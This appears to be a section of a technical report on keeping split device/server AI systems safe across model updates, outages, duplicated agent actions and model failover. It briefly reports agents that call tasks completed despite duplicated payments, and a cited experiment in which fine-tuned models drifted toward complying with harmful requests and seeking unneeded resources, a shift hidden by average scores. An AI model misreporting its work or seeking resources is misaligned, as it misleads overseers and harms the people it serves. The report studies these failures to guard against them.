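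The team could not tell what had changed. The providers might have updated the weights, lowered the numerical precision to save money, or switched to new hardware. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The count includes only large shifts, so the true number may be higher.

### Why a better server model can make the system worse

In a split system, the device has to interpret what the server sends. Suppose the delivery robot's server sends two features. The number a measures how close the nearest obstacle on the left is, from 0 for far away to 1 for touching, and b does the same for the right. The robot's action head steers to the right at

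0.5 × (a − b) metres per second

For an obstacle on the left, the server sends a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the robot moves right at 0.3 metres per second. The operator then installs a retrained model that detects obstacles more accurately but produces the same two features in reverse order. The robot now receives a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 and moves left at the same speed, towards the obstacle.

Training does not fix the order of the features, because any head trained together with the new features would learn to read them correctly. More generally, if z is the list of old features and w is the head's list of weights, the robot's output is w·z. A retrained model might produce Rz, where R is any reversible mixing of the features. A new head with weights wR⁻¹ would give the old output, but the old head computes w·Rz, which could be anything. The operator's own tests would not show the problem if they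 use a matching head. A check of the message format would not show it either, because the number of features is the same.

The first Gemini Robotics model and CloudEdgeVLA both have an on-board part that depends on the server's features in this way. A safety filter can have the same weakness. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* relies on the large model to identify the right object, so after an update to that model it might allow contact with the wrong object.

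A text interface tolerates model changes better, but instructions written for an old model can still suit a new one badly. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic advises developers to remove verification instructions written for earlier models, because they make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much. Extra checking makes a robot wait longer for an answer. If an update raised the delivery robot's delay from 0.5 to 1 second, its top safe speed would fall from 2.0 to 1.5 metres per second, however good the answers were.

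*Backward-compatible training* reduces the feature problem. Engineers keep a copy of the old device head, leave its weights fixed and train the new server model to minimise

loss = error with the new head + λ × error with the old head

A larger λ makes the new features easier for old devices to read but limits how much the new model can improve. The method also requires the server's operator to have the device's head, which is easy for a company that makes both parts but hardly practical for a provider with thousands of customers. Even then, training lowers the old head's average error but does not limit its error in any one scene. A simpler remedy is for the server to send finished actions, whose meaning stays fixed, but the device then loses the benefit of combining the server's features with a current image.

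### New errors behind a higher average

Suppose the robot's makers test two versions of a model on the same 1,000 street scenes. The old version is right in 950 and the new one in 970:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 935 | 15 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 15 |

The *negative flip rate* is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Here it is 15/1,000, or 1.5%, so half of the new model's 30 errors are new. This rate can't be calculated from the two averages alone, which are compatible with any value from 0% to 3%.

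New errors can be worse than old ones because nobody has prepared for them. If the makers had found all 50 of the old model's errors and planned routes that avoid the scenes that cause them, the old model would make none of these errors in service. The update would then add 15 errors that no precautions cover.

Because a model's answers vary, some apparent flips are noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the same versions the same questions again, the answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. With that much noise, a negative flip rate of 1.5% would mean little. Kaplan recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from an unchanged model to estimate how much they differ by chance.

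Kaplan's experiment shows how an average can hide a change in safety. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests and to seek resources they did not need. In an earlier, broader test, the average score across seven traits did not change, because the change was concentrated in a few of them.

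One of the two models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause such drift. But a device with a short response deadline is likely to use little or no reasoning, so a provider that tests its update only with reasoning on could miss the behaviour the device will get.

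### Which guarantees survive an update

A guarantee survives if none of its premises mentions the server's model:

| Guarantee | What it depends on | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| An on-board filter with its own sensors keeps the robot from hitting the bin | Sensors, brakes and the robot's motion | Still holds |
| The robot never waits past its response deadline | Its safety margin and an on-board fallback | Still holds |
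| The car switches to on-board planning when the server is usually too slow | Measured response times | Needs new measurements |
| A filter that gets positions from the server keeps its distance | The largest position error | Needs a new error limit |
| An old image changes the action only slightly | The smoothness of the network | Needs a new calculation |
| Collisions are rare | Trips with the tested model | Needs new trips |

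The on-board filter's proof still holds when the server's model changes because it covers any command, though only for the harms in its barrier function. After a bad update, the filter might have to intervene far more often, and the robot could stop in places its makers never expected.

An error limit applies only to a particular model. Suppose an operator wanted to reduce delay and replaced the slowest method Bricher and Müller tested for locating people with the faster but less precise one. A robot still using the old limit would keep 62 centimetres too little distance to allow for position errors.

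A smoothness bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Suppose the designers have proved that the robot's speed command changes by at most 0.4 metres per second for each metre the robot moves. If the network uses an image taken half a metre back, the command can be off by at most 0.2 metres per second. The bound depends on the network's weights, so retraining can change it. A retrained network might be more accurate on average but have a limit of 1.6, which would allow an error of 0.8 metres per second.

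### The evidence starts again

A test record loses the most in an update. Suppose serious failures happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the makers can therefore be 95% confident that

r < 3/n

A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night for two weeks collects 336,000 hours of operation. If there are no serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9 per million hours. At that rate, the fleet would have 78 serious failures a year, so two weeks without a failure don't rule out a rate that no city would accept. A single failure in those two weeks would raise the bound to about 14 per million hours.

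If the operator then updates the model, the count returns to zero. The time between updates therefore limits what the fleet can ever show:

| Time between updates | Fleet hours | Lowest bound, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24,000 | 125 |
| 2 weeks | 336,000 | 8.9 |
| 3 months | 2.2 million | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 8.8 million | 0.34 |

To show a failure rate below one in ten million hours, the fleet would need to run the same model for 30 million hours without a failure, which would take almost three and a half years.

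The makers can carry old evidence over if they can show that the new model would have acted in the same way. In any hour, the new model can fail only if the old one would have failed too or if the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

The rule of 3/n applies to disagreements as well. To show that they occur fewer than 9 times per million hours, the makers would need another 336,000 hours with no disagreement that matters. The robots need not drive those hours again, because a data centre can replay recordings of old trips. At 20 requests a second, the recordings would contain 24 billion requests. Wang and colleagues measured 100 requests a second on one data-centre chip, and at that rate 1,000 chips would need about three days.

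A replay is only valid until the old and new models output different actions. If the new model would have turned left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording shows a street that the robot would not have entered. An update meant to change the robot's behaviour will also produce many such differences, and someone has to judge whether each one is an improvement.

### Version pinning and checks

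*Version pinning* fixes the exact model and serving configuration that answer a device's requests. Many providers offer endpoints with a fixed version, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that users have "no practical way to verify this consistency". A pin often covers only the weights, and such a pin would not have prevented the Claude faults of 2025, which came from routing, server settings and a compiler.

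Pinning a version also preserves its faults, and the provider has to reserve hardware for every version still in use. Pinning doesn't help when the model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did within hours of a government order. A company that runs published weights on its own server avoids most of these problems, but it has to pay for the hardware and fix any faults itself.

A device can check the version each time it connects. The server sends a short code computed from its weights, prompt and settings, and the device compares it with a list of tested versions. If the code isn't on the list, the device uses its fallback. An unexpected update would therefore send every device in the fleet to its fallback at once, with the same effect on traffic as the mass stop in Wuhan. An operator can avoid this by keeping the old version running until every device has approved the new one, and by having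 devices check before a trip instead of during it.

The code is only the server's word, so a suspicious customer might test the answers as well. Hourly checks with the letter "x" would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach on a large gateway returned the probabilities that this requires. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that needs only the answers:

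1. Send the model many short inputs, three times each, with its randomness turned down as far as possible.
2. Keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. The model's top two choices are almost tied on these.
3. Send these inputs again later. If even a tiny change to the model has broken the tie, one answer will disappear or a new one will appear.

Suitable inputs were easy to find on most commercial models, and the test cost a thirtieth as much as earlier methods of this kind. But the test cannot show whether a change is dangerous. Cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given answer would be stronger evidence of the model's identity, but one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too long for a moving robot.

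### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In *shadow running*, the new model receives the same live requests as the old one, but the device never acts on its answers. This reveals negative flips under real conditions without exposing anyone to them. It roughly doubles the computation needed during the trial, and like a replay, it cannot show what would have happened if the device had acted differently.

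A *staged release* gives the new model to a few devices first. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and an update contains a fault that causes an average of one collision per 1,000 hours of driving. The company takes 12 hours to notice the fault and restore the old version. If it updates all the robots at once, it should expect about 12 collisions. If it updates only 10, it should expect 0.12. But in a one-day trial, 10 robots drive only 240 hours in total, so there is only a 21% chance that the fault causes any collision. A small, short stage therefore limits the harm to the public during the trial, but a stage without collisions is weak evidence that the update is safe.

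Real faults can take much longer than 12 hours to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding assistant worse in March and April 2026. They affected the software and instructions around the model, not its weights:

| Change | Time until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 34 days |
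| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| A system prompt that asked for shorter answers | 4 days |

The shorter-answers prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. The changes also reached different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Overlapping staged releases can cause the same confusion, which is a good reason to release one change at a time. Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

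*Rollback*, or returning to the previous version, works only if that version is still available and every device can still read its output. If the company has already updated the robots' action heads to match the new features, it has to roll those back too. Rollback also brings back any faults the update fixed.

### The case for fast updates

Testing an update leaves the old model's faults in place for longer. Fable 5's new classifier took about two weeks to develop and blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards in more than 99% of cases. Customers who insisted on keeping the old configuration would have remained vulnerable to that method.

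Suppose the delivery robots have a known fault that causes one collision every 100,000 hours. The repair is ready, but there is a 5% chance that it contains the new fault from the staged-release example. The company can release it at once, try it on 100 robots for a day, or test it for four weeks:

| Plan | Collisions from the old fault | Collisions from the update | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
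| Release at once | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 robots for a day, then all | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Four weeks of tests, then all | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

(The last row assumes that the tests catch every new fault. The table leaves out the extra time needed to repair a faulty update.)

The one-day trial does best because 100 robots drive 2,400 hours in a day, enough for a 91% chance of at least one collision if the new fault exists. Four weeks of testing is the worst choice, although it produces the most evidence about the new model. The ranking depends on the numbers. For example, if the old fault caused one collision every ten million hours, four weeks of testing would lead to only 0.07 expected collisions and would be the best plan.

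The company rarely knows these numbers in advance, least of all the chance that an update contains a serious new fault. An on-board filter makes the choice less critical because it prevents some of the collisions that a bad update would cause, and the company does not have to redo the filter's proof each time the server changes.

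## Software agents that depend on a remote model

A software agent, such as a coding assistant or a program that pays a company's bills, is also split between a local program, which serves as the device, and a model on a remote server. It relies on outside services, such as a bank or a code-hosting site, to carry out its actions.

Delay alone seldom does harm when a software agent depends on a remote model. A half-written report does not change if the model takes an extra minute to answer, whereas the delivery robot would have travelled 120 metres in that time. But an agent that stops partway can leave a transfer, a deletion or a software release half done, and waiting does not finish or undo it.

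### When the world changes before the agent acts

An agent reads a page, sends it to the model and acts on the answer some seconds later, when the page may have changed. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load over the spot the agent has decided to click, so that the click opens the advertisement. The paper tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem widespread. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the same gap between checking and acting in agents that handle email, calendars and bank accounts.

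Agents can reduce the risk of acting on outdated information by checking it again just before they act. A safety margin does not help much, because a price or a file can change completely in an instant. Jiang, Liu and colleagues' version of this check cuts the gap between reading and acting from seconds to about a tenth of a second. If a price changes once a minute on average, an agent that acts five seconds after reading it has an 8% chance of acting on the wrong price. With a gap of a tenth of a second, the chance is about 0.2%.

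Some services can eliminate the gap between checking a condition and acting on it by doing both in one step. If the agent sends "buy this if it costs at most £80", the shop refuses the order when the price is above £80.

A stale check helped cause a very large outage at the cloud provider AWS on 19 October 2025, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A program that updates network addresses checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. Unusual delays then held it up while a second program applied a newer plan. The first program overwrote that plan with its old one, and a clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB, a major database service, with no address. No AI model was involved, but an agent that checks only at the start of a long task can make the same mistake.

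### Where one step can break

Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to pay a supplier £400, record the payment and email a receipt. The payment goes like this:

1. The device sends the model the invoice and a record of the task so far.
2. The model answers "pay £400".
3. The device sends the request to the bank.
4. The bank moves the money.
5. The bank sends a confirmation.
6. The device saves the confirmation and asks the model for the next action.

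A break does different damage at each point:

| Where the break happens | State of the payment | Effect of trying again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model answers | Not made | Harmless |
| Request lost on its way to the bank | Not made | Pays once, as intended |
| Confirmation lost on its way back | Made | Pays twice |
| Request delayed, and the agent retries meanwhile | Not made yet | Pays twice |
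| After the confirmation, before the next step | Made, but missing from the books | Pays twice if the device did not save the confirmation |

A lost request, a lost confirmation and a delayed request leave the device with the same evidence, which is that no reply came.

Lost replies are more common in long tasks. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a lost reply, a 40-step task has a 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, chance of losing at least one. With 200 steps, the chance is 63%. Most lost replies are harmless because the agent was only reading something. If ten of the 40 steps change something, about 5% of tasks lose the reply to a change. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 49 in which the agent does not know whether a change took effect.

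### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested what agents do next. Nine models worked through office tasks, such as billing customers or announcing a software release, on six simulated services. Li's software deliberately broke one request per run and kept its own list of what each service had really done. The study covers 25,930 runs. The table shows how often an agent duplicated an action after each fault:

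| What happened to the request | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Done, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Done, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| Still on its way, done 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 75% |

The strong models nearly always checked whether an action had taken effect before retrying it. This works if the action has already taken effect, but fails if the request is still in transit. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more before resending duplicated the action. Nearly all of them were using services that take two or three minutes to show new entries, so they checked too early.

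For the company with 49 uncertain tasks a day, strong models would cause about one duplicate every four days if every fault were a lost confirmation, and about 27 a day if every fault were a delayed request. Li did not measure how often each fault occurs in real services, so these figures are not estimates of the rate at any real company.

A better model would not solve the problem of delayed requests. Li proves this by comparing two situations:

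1. In one, the request is lost. In the other, it is delayed for longer than the agent is willing to wait.
2. Until the delayed request arrives, the agent sees the same thing in both, a missing reply and an account with no payment.
3. An agent that always finishes the task must eventually send the request again in the first situation.
4. It will therefore do so in the second as well, and the supplier gets paid twice.

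The agent can escape only by giving up, by asking someone who knows, or by knowing the longest possible delay.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. In Li's tests, every required action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without this resending, but in only 50% of runs with it. The agents' reports were little help in detecting duplicates, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

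### Request identifiers

The standard remedy is a *request identifier*, also called an idempotency key. The device attaches a unique code to the payment request and reuses it whenever it resends that request. The bank carries out the payment for each code at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the device can safely resend until it gets a reply.

Li gave every service this feature and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because agents used the identifiers in 98% of the runs with a fault. Another test compared identifiers with waiting, using requests that could arrive anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours late:

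| Method | Every action done exactly once | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Identifiers, attached by a small program | 94% | 1.5 min |

Identifiers prevent duplicates only if the agent keeps the same one when it retries. None of the 432 retries that kept the original identifier caused a duplicate. The agent made up a new identifier for two other retries, and both caused duplicates.

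It is therefore safer for the device to choose the identifier than to leave it to the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's name, the type of action, its contents and a time period. But if the period is an hour, a payment sent at 9:59 and repeated at 10:01 gets two different identifiers, so the bank could pay it twice. If the period is a day, the bank will ignore a second payment of £400 that the company does owe. The device can avoid both problems by creating a random identifier when the model first decides to pay, and saving it before sending anything.

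The service also has to support identifiers. In Li's standard set-up, which copies common industry practice, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed identifiers supported them.

### Checkpoints and recovery

Identifiers prevent a second payment, but an agent that crashes also needs a *checkpoint*, a saved record of the task that shows what it had already done and lets it resume. The device should record "about to send payment 17" before it sends the request, and the result afterwards. When it restarts, it looks for entries without a result and queries the service about each one. If the service cannot report what happened, the device should refer the question to a person.

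Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these parts separately by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments. In 200 tests where the agent repeated a request, simple versions duplicated the action 117 times and the full version never did. When Xu switched off the step that queries the service about what happened, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, the agent could not establish whether the action had taken place.

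The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That probably matters little for an agent that waits several seconds for each answer from its model. The tests ran on single machines with a simulated service, so they did not cover failures that involve several computers.

A checkpoint is also useless if the agent cannot reach it. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI reported "intermittent errors starting and resuming" tasks in the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, according to IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 4 December 2026* (2026). If a company's only record of a half-finished task is on the provider's server, it may have to wait for the provider to restore access before it can clean up.

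### Undoing half a task

If the agent cannot finish a task, it can sometimes undo the steps it has taken through *compensating actions*, such as refunding a payment or reinstalling the old version after a bad release. It normally undoes the most recent step first. Each compensating action needs its own request identifier, since a lost reply could otherwise lead to two refunds.

Compensation is often incomplete. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice for a while. Other steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A careful designer therefore puts easily reversed steps first and irreversible ones last. The bookkeeping agent could enter the payment as pending, then pay, and email the supplier only after the bank confirms.

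On their own, agents do not seem to take extra care with irreversible actions. In Li's study, agents that got an uncertain result repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a reversible one. The difference could be due to chance.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry time limits what a forgotten or disconnected agent can still do. It also limits how long a delayed request can still take effect. If the bank rejects any payment request more than two minutes old, the agent can wait two minutes, plus a little for differences between clocks and for the account page to update, and then rely on what the page shows. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds raised the share of runs without missing or repeated actions from 39% to 99%.

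Expiry can also cause damage if renewal depends on the system that has failed. During the 2025 cloud outage, login credentials expired on some of AWS's data-analysis machines. Software then tried to replace the machines, but the outage prevented new ones from starting. AWS restored the last of these systems almost 14 hours after the main disruption ended.

Renewal can also fail when too many renewals are attempted at once. In the same outage, AWS's control software had to renew its hold on so many servers that renewals expired before they could finish, and the software queued them again. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some machines. Agents that all retry immediately after an outage can have the same effect on a model provider, so each should wait a random, increasing time between attempts.

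An agent's permission should last at least as long as the longest group of steps that must happen together, including retries. Its permission to undo those steps should last longer.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

The 40-step calculation is valid only if replies are lost independently, but an outage cuts off all replies at once. If a company runs 1,000 one-hour tasks a day, spread evenly, about 42 are in progress at any moment, and an outage stops all of them partway.

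Such events are fairly frequent. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a morning when three large providers failed together, and IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records a later fault that affected nearly all of Anthropic's current models.

| Date | What failed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October 2025 | Many AWS services in Northern Virginia | About 14.5 hours |
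| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex | 34 minutes, then a further period of errors |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | Up to about 3.5 hours |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude, including Claude Code | Until 9:16 am Pacific time |
| 23 November 2026 | Claude, including Claude Code | 1 hour 18 minutes |

An agent can also lose access to a service while its model works normally. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Atlassian, which many companies use to run projects, among the services affected by the October 2025 AWS outage. On 25 November 2026, a fault at the code-hosting site GitHub prevented some Codex users from merging code or getting automatic reviews, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges*.

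These accounts give the times and causes of outages, but not the number of tasks that agents left half done or of payments, messages or releases that they repeated afterwards, so the harm from real outages remains unknown.

### What injected faults show

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with normal tools and with tools deliberately given a mix of faults drawn from public bug reports. With the faulty tools, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still ran to the end in more than 90% of cases, so most of the damage was poor work rather than visible crashes. A model with 120 billion parameters handled the faults no better than one with 20 billion. More than 90% of the injected faults were permanent, because people tend to report bugs that persist, so the test is harsher than a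 short outage.

Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar pattern in *AgentCheck*. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they had usually accepted a wrong answer from a tool and carried on confidently. Unlike a timeout, a wrong answer doesn't alert the agent that something is wrong.

Older tests do not detect duplicate actions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) and *WAREX* (2025) expose agents to common network failures, but Li points out that such studies measure whether the agent completes the task, not whether a failed request took effect. An agent that retries a payment and pays a supplier twice can therefore pass these tests.

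### Switching models in the middle of a task

When a provider fails, a device can send the rest of the task to another company's model, which is called *failover*. The new model then continues a plan it did not make, using permissions that the developers tested with a different model.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured how well one model continues another's work. In 58,000 runs on programming problems, they switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company. The new model received either the full record of the work so far or only the edited files. The table gives the share of problems solved:

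| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Switch with full record | Switch with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 61% | 79% | 69% | 72% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 59% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 55% | 76% | 66% | 61% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 64% | 86% | 81% | 75% |

A strong model that took over from a weaker one did worse than it would have done alone, and it did better without the weaker model's record. A weak model that took over from a strong one benefited from the strong model's record. How much of the record to hand over therefore depends on which model is taking over.

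If the device drops the record to improve the substitute model's work, it may also lose the fact that it has sent a payment and is still waiting for confirmation. The substitute would then treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. The device should therefore keep the list of actions and request identifiers outside the conversation and preserve it through any change of model.

The timing of a handover between models also matters. *AgentBaton* (2026) studied planned handovers from a strong model to a cheaper one and found that they tended to succeed once a working draft existed, tests had provided some feedback and the remaining work was narrow. An outage can come at any point, including the middle of a large change, when none of these conditions is met.

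None of these experiments measured harm. Ganz and colleagues counted solved problems and costs, and they switched only between models from the same company, which would probably not be possible in an outage that affects the whole company. There is no good evidence on how often a substitute misuses a permission or repeats an action. As with an update, the original model's safety record does not carry over to the substitute.

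A cautious design gives the substitute model less freedom than the original. The substitute could first check every unconfirmed action, then finish or reverse the group of steps in progress, then only read and draft until a person approves more. Developers can also test the substitute in advance on tasks that another model has left half finished. They should still plan for having no model, since outages at three services overlapped on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to fail at once. Xinhua reports that nobody had confirmed a common cause.

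### When the safety checks are remote too

The device may depend on remote computers for its safety checks as well as its model. Four common ones need different defaults when the connection fails:

| Remote function | What the device observes when it fails | Cautious default |
|---|---|---|
| Content check, which screens proposed actions | No verdict | Hold the action |
| Monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble | Often nothing | Keep a local log and allow only reversible actions |
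| Human approval | No reply | Treat silence as a refusal |
| Stop command | Nothing, as in normal operation | Halt unless someone renews permission to continue |

The stop command is the hardest case because the operator normally sends nothing, so an agent that waits for the word "stop" will keep working if the link fails. The remedy is to let the agent work only while it holds a short-lived permission that the operator's computer keeps renewing. If the permission lasts 70 seconds and is renewed every 20, the agent can miss two renewals in a row without stopping, and it will halt no more than 70 seconds after the last renewal it receives.

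Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if it blocks actions when a check fails, and *fail-open* if it allows them. Xu gave agents invalid or outdated permissions in 100 trials of each design. The fail-open version carried out the forbidden action every time, and the fail-closed version never did. Blocking alone did not measurably slow the software. The trials did not test what happens when the permission service stops responding.

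A check can also return an invalid answer. AWS designed its customer support site to skip an account check if the check failed. In the 2025 outage, the check gave invalid answers instead of failing, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. A device's designers should therefore decide in advance how it handles both missing and invalid answers.

Human approval depends on the messaging service that carries it. A company that asks for approval through Slack could have lost the ability to get it in October 2025 while its model was still running. Automatic review has a similar weakness. A fault at GitHub could stop a review from arriving, so the rule for releasing code should require a completed review, not just the absence of objections.

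One safeguard can also weaken another. Li added a program that was supposed to check before any retry. When requests were delayed, this reduced how often one strong model asked a human from 12% of runs to 3%. The model's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the program, like the model, could not detect requests still in transit.

For most office work, an agent that can't reach a check had better halt than continue, since a task such as paying an invoice can usually wait 78 minutes. But the agent should halt between groups of steps, not in the middle of one, just as the delivery robot should not stop halfway across a road. Before starting a group, it should have every approval the group needs, permissions that will last until the group is finished, and approval for the actions that would undo it.

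Halting is more dangerous when the agent's job is to keep a service running. If the agent adds computers to a hospital's booking system as demand grows, a halt at the busiest hour could take the system down. Letting the agent continue without checks would leave a possibly faulty model in charge of the hospital's computers. A small local program can take over, with fixed rules such as "add at most two computers an hour and delete nothing". Like a robot's on-board filter, this program needs no remote model, and its developers can test it thoroughly before an outage.

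## Building a safety case for a split system

On-board filters, response deadlines and fallbacks each protect a split system against some failures. A safety case has to show that together they cover every way the server can fail the device, including while the device is switching to its fallback.

### The contract between device and server

Engineers can write this argument as a *contract*, which pairs an assumption about the rest of the system with a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. Take the delivery robot, which sees 2 metres ahead and drives at up to 2 metres per second. Its contract for stationary obstacles might have two clauses:

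1. If each answer arrives within 0.25 seconds of its image, comes from an approved version of the model and locates obstacles to within 20 centimetres, the robot stops before it hits anything.
2. If any of these conditions fails, the device notices within 0.05 seconds and brakes, which is safe without the server.

The robot takes 20 images a second, so an obstacle can be in view for up to 0.05 seconds before the robot captures it. When the answer arrives on time, the robot travels 0.6 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking. Adding 20 centimetres for position error brings the distance it needs to 1.8 metres. When the answer is late, the robot brakes after 0.35 seconds and needs 1.7 metres. Both distances fit within 2 metres. If the device took half a second to notice the missing answer, the robot would need 2.6 metres and could hit the obstacle even if its brakes worked perfectly.

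Contracts can be circular. Suppose the server locates obstacles to within 20 centimetres only while the robot drives at 2 metres per second or less, because faster movement blurs the images. Suppose also that the robot keeps to that speed only if the server's answers are accurate. Each guarantee then assumes the other. Chen, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Network Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, prove that such reasoning is sound if both assumptions hold at the start, for example while the robot is parked, and the guarantees at each time step imply the assumptions at the next. They used this reasoning to keep a simulated power grid within safe limits, treating each part's effect on its neighbours as a disturbance of limited size.

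If an assumption fails at one step, the proof does not apply to any later step. The device therefore needs its fallback and must restore the starting conditions before it relies on the server again. A robot that reconnects while moving might first have to slow down and wait for several good answers in a row.

The server's operator rarely guarantees its side of the contract. Cloud providers typically promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month, and give a partial refund if it is not. A promise of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of outage a month and may not limit how long a single answer takes. The safety case must therefore rest mainly on the second clause.

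### Checking the conditions while the robot drives

The device can test each condition on every answer, but every test has gaps:

| Condition | Check on the device | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is fresh | The device stamps each image, the server returns the stamp, and the device calculates the answer's age | A frozen camera that keeps supplying an old image with a new stamp |
| No answer is missing or repeated | Sequence number | A missing latest answer, until a later one arrives |
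| The model is approved | Version identifier in each answer | A change that leaves the identifier the same |
| The answer arrived intact | Checksum | Damage that happened before the server computed the checksum |
| The input resembles the tests | Limits on brightness, blur and speed | An unfamiliar object in good light |
| The answer is plausible | Limits on positions and commands | A wrong answer within those limits |

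Small design choices affect how well these checks work. On the clothes-folding robot that Wu and colleagues timed, images took about 50 milliseconds to reach the host computer. If the delivery robot had the same lag and stamped its images on arrival, every answer would be 50 milliseconds older than it seemed, and the robot would travel 10 centimetres in that time. A sequence number with 256 values repeats every 12.8 seconds at 20 messages a second, so an answer delayed by exactly that long would look current. A larger counter or a time stamp prevents this.

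The error limit is the hardest condition to check, because the device would need the right answer for comparison. Checking that inputs and outputs stay within their limits gives only indirect evidence. A better check compares the server's answer with an independent measurement, such as the distance from an on-board radar. If the server reports the nearest obstacle at 6 metres and the radar measures 2, the device should rely on neither and slow down. But the radar cannot confirm whether an object is a child or a bin.

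Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the device has five checks, and each wrongly rejects one good answer in 100,000. The robot receives 72,000 answers an hour, so it would switch to its fallback unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Each use of the fallback carries some risk, so an oversensitive check can make the robot less safe. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring two failures in a row, but the device then takes longer to respond to a real fault, and the contract has to allow for the extra time.

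### The black channel

Factories have used similar checks for decades. An emergency stop button may send its signal over the same network as ordinary production data, through switches that nobody designed for safety. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety communication on industrial networks, lets engineers treat that network as a *black channel*. They assume that it can lose, delay, repeat, reorder, misdirect or corrupt any message, and they put all the detection in the equipment at the two ends:

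1. The sender adds a counter or time stamp, a code for the connection and a checksum to each message.
2. The ordinary network carries the message.
3. The receiver checks all three and restarts a timer.
4. If a check fails or the timer runs out, the receiver switches to a safe state, such as stopping the machine.

The engineers therefore don't have to certify every cable and switch, and they can replace the network without redoing the whole safety argument. This suits delivery robots, whose makers cannot inspect the phone network.

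The standard also recommends that undetected communication errors account for at most 1% of the safety function's allowed failure rate. At SIL 3, the second-highest level of industrial safety integrity, a function that runs continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, so the recommended limit for the link is one undetected error per billion hours.

A 32-bit checksum misses roughly one corrupted message in 4.3 billion. If one in 1,000 of the robot's messages were corrupted, or 72 an hour, the checksum would miss about one every 60 million hours. A 32-bit checksum would therefore not meet the SIL 3 limit, but a longer one would.

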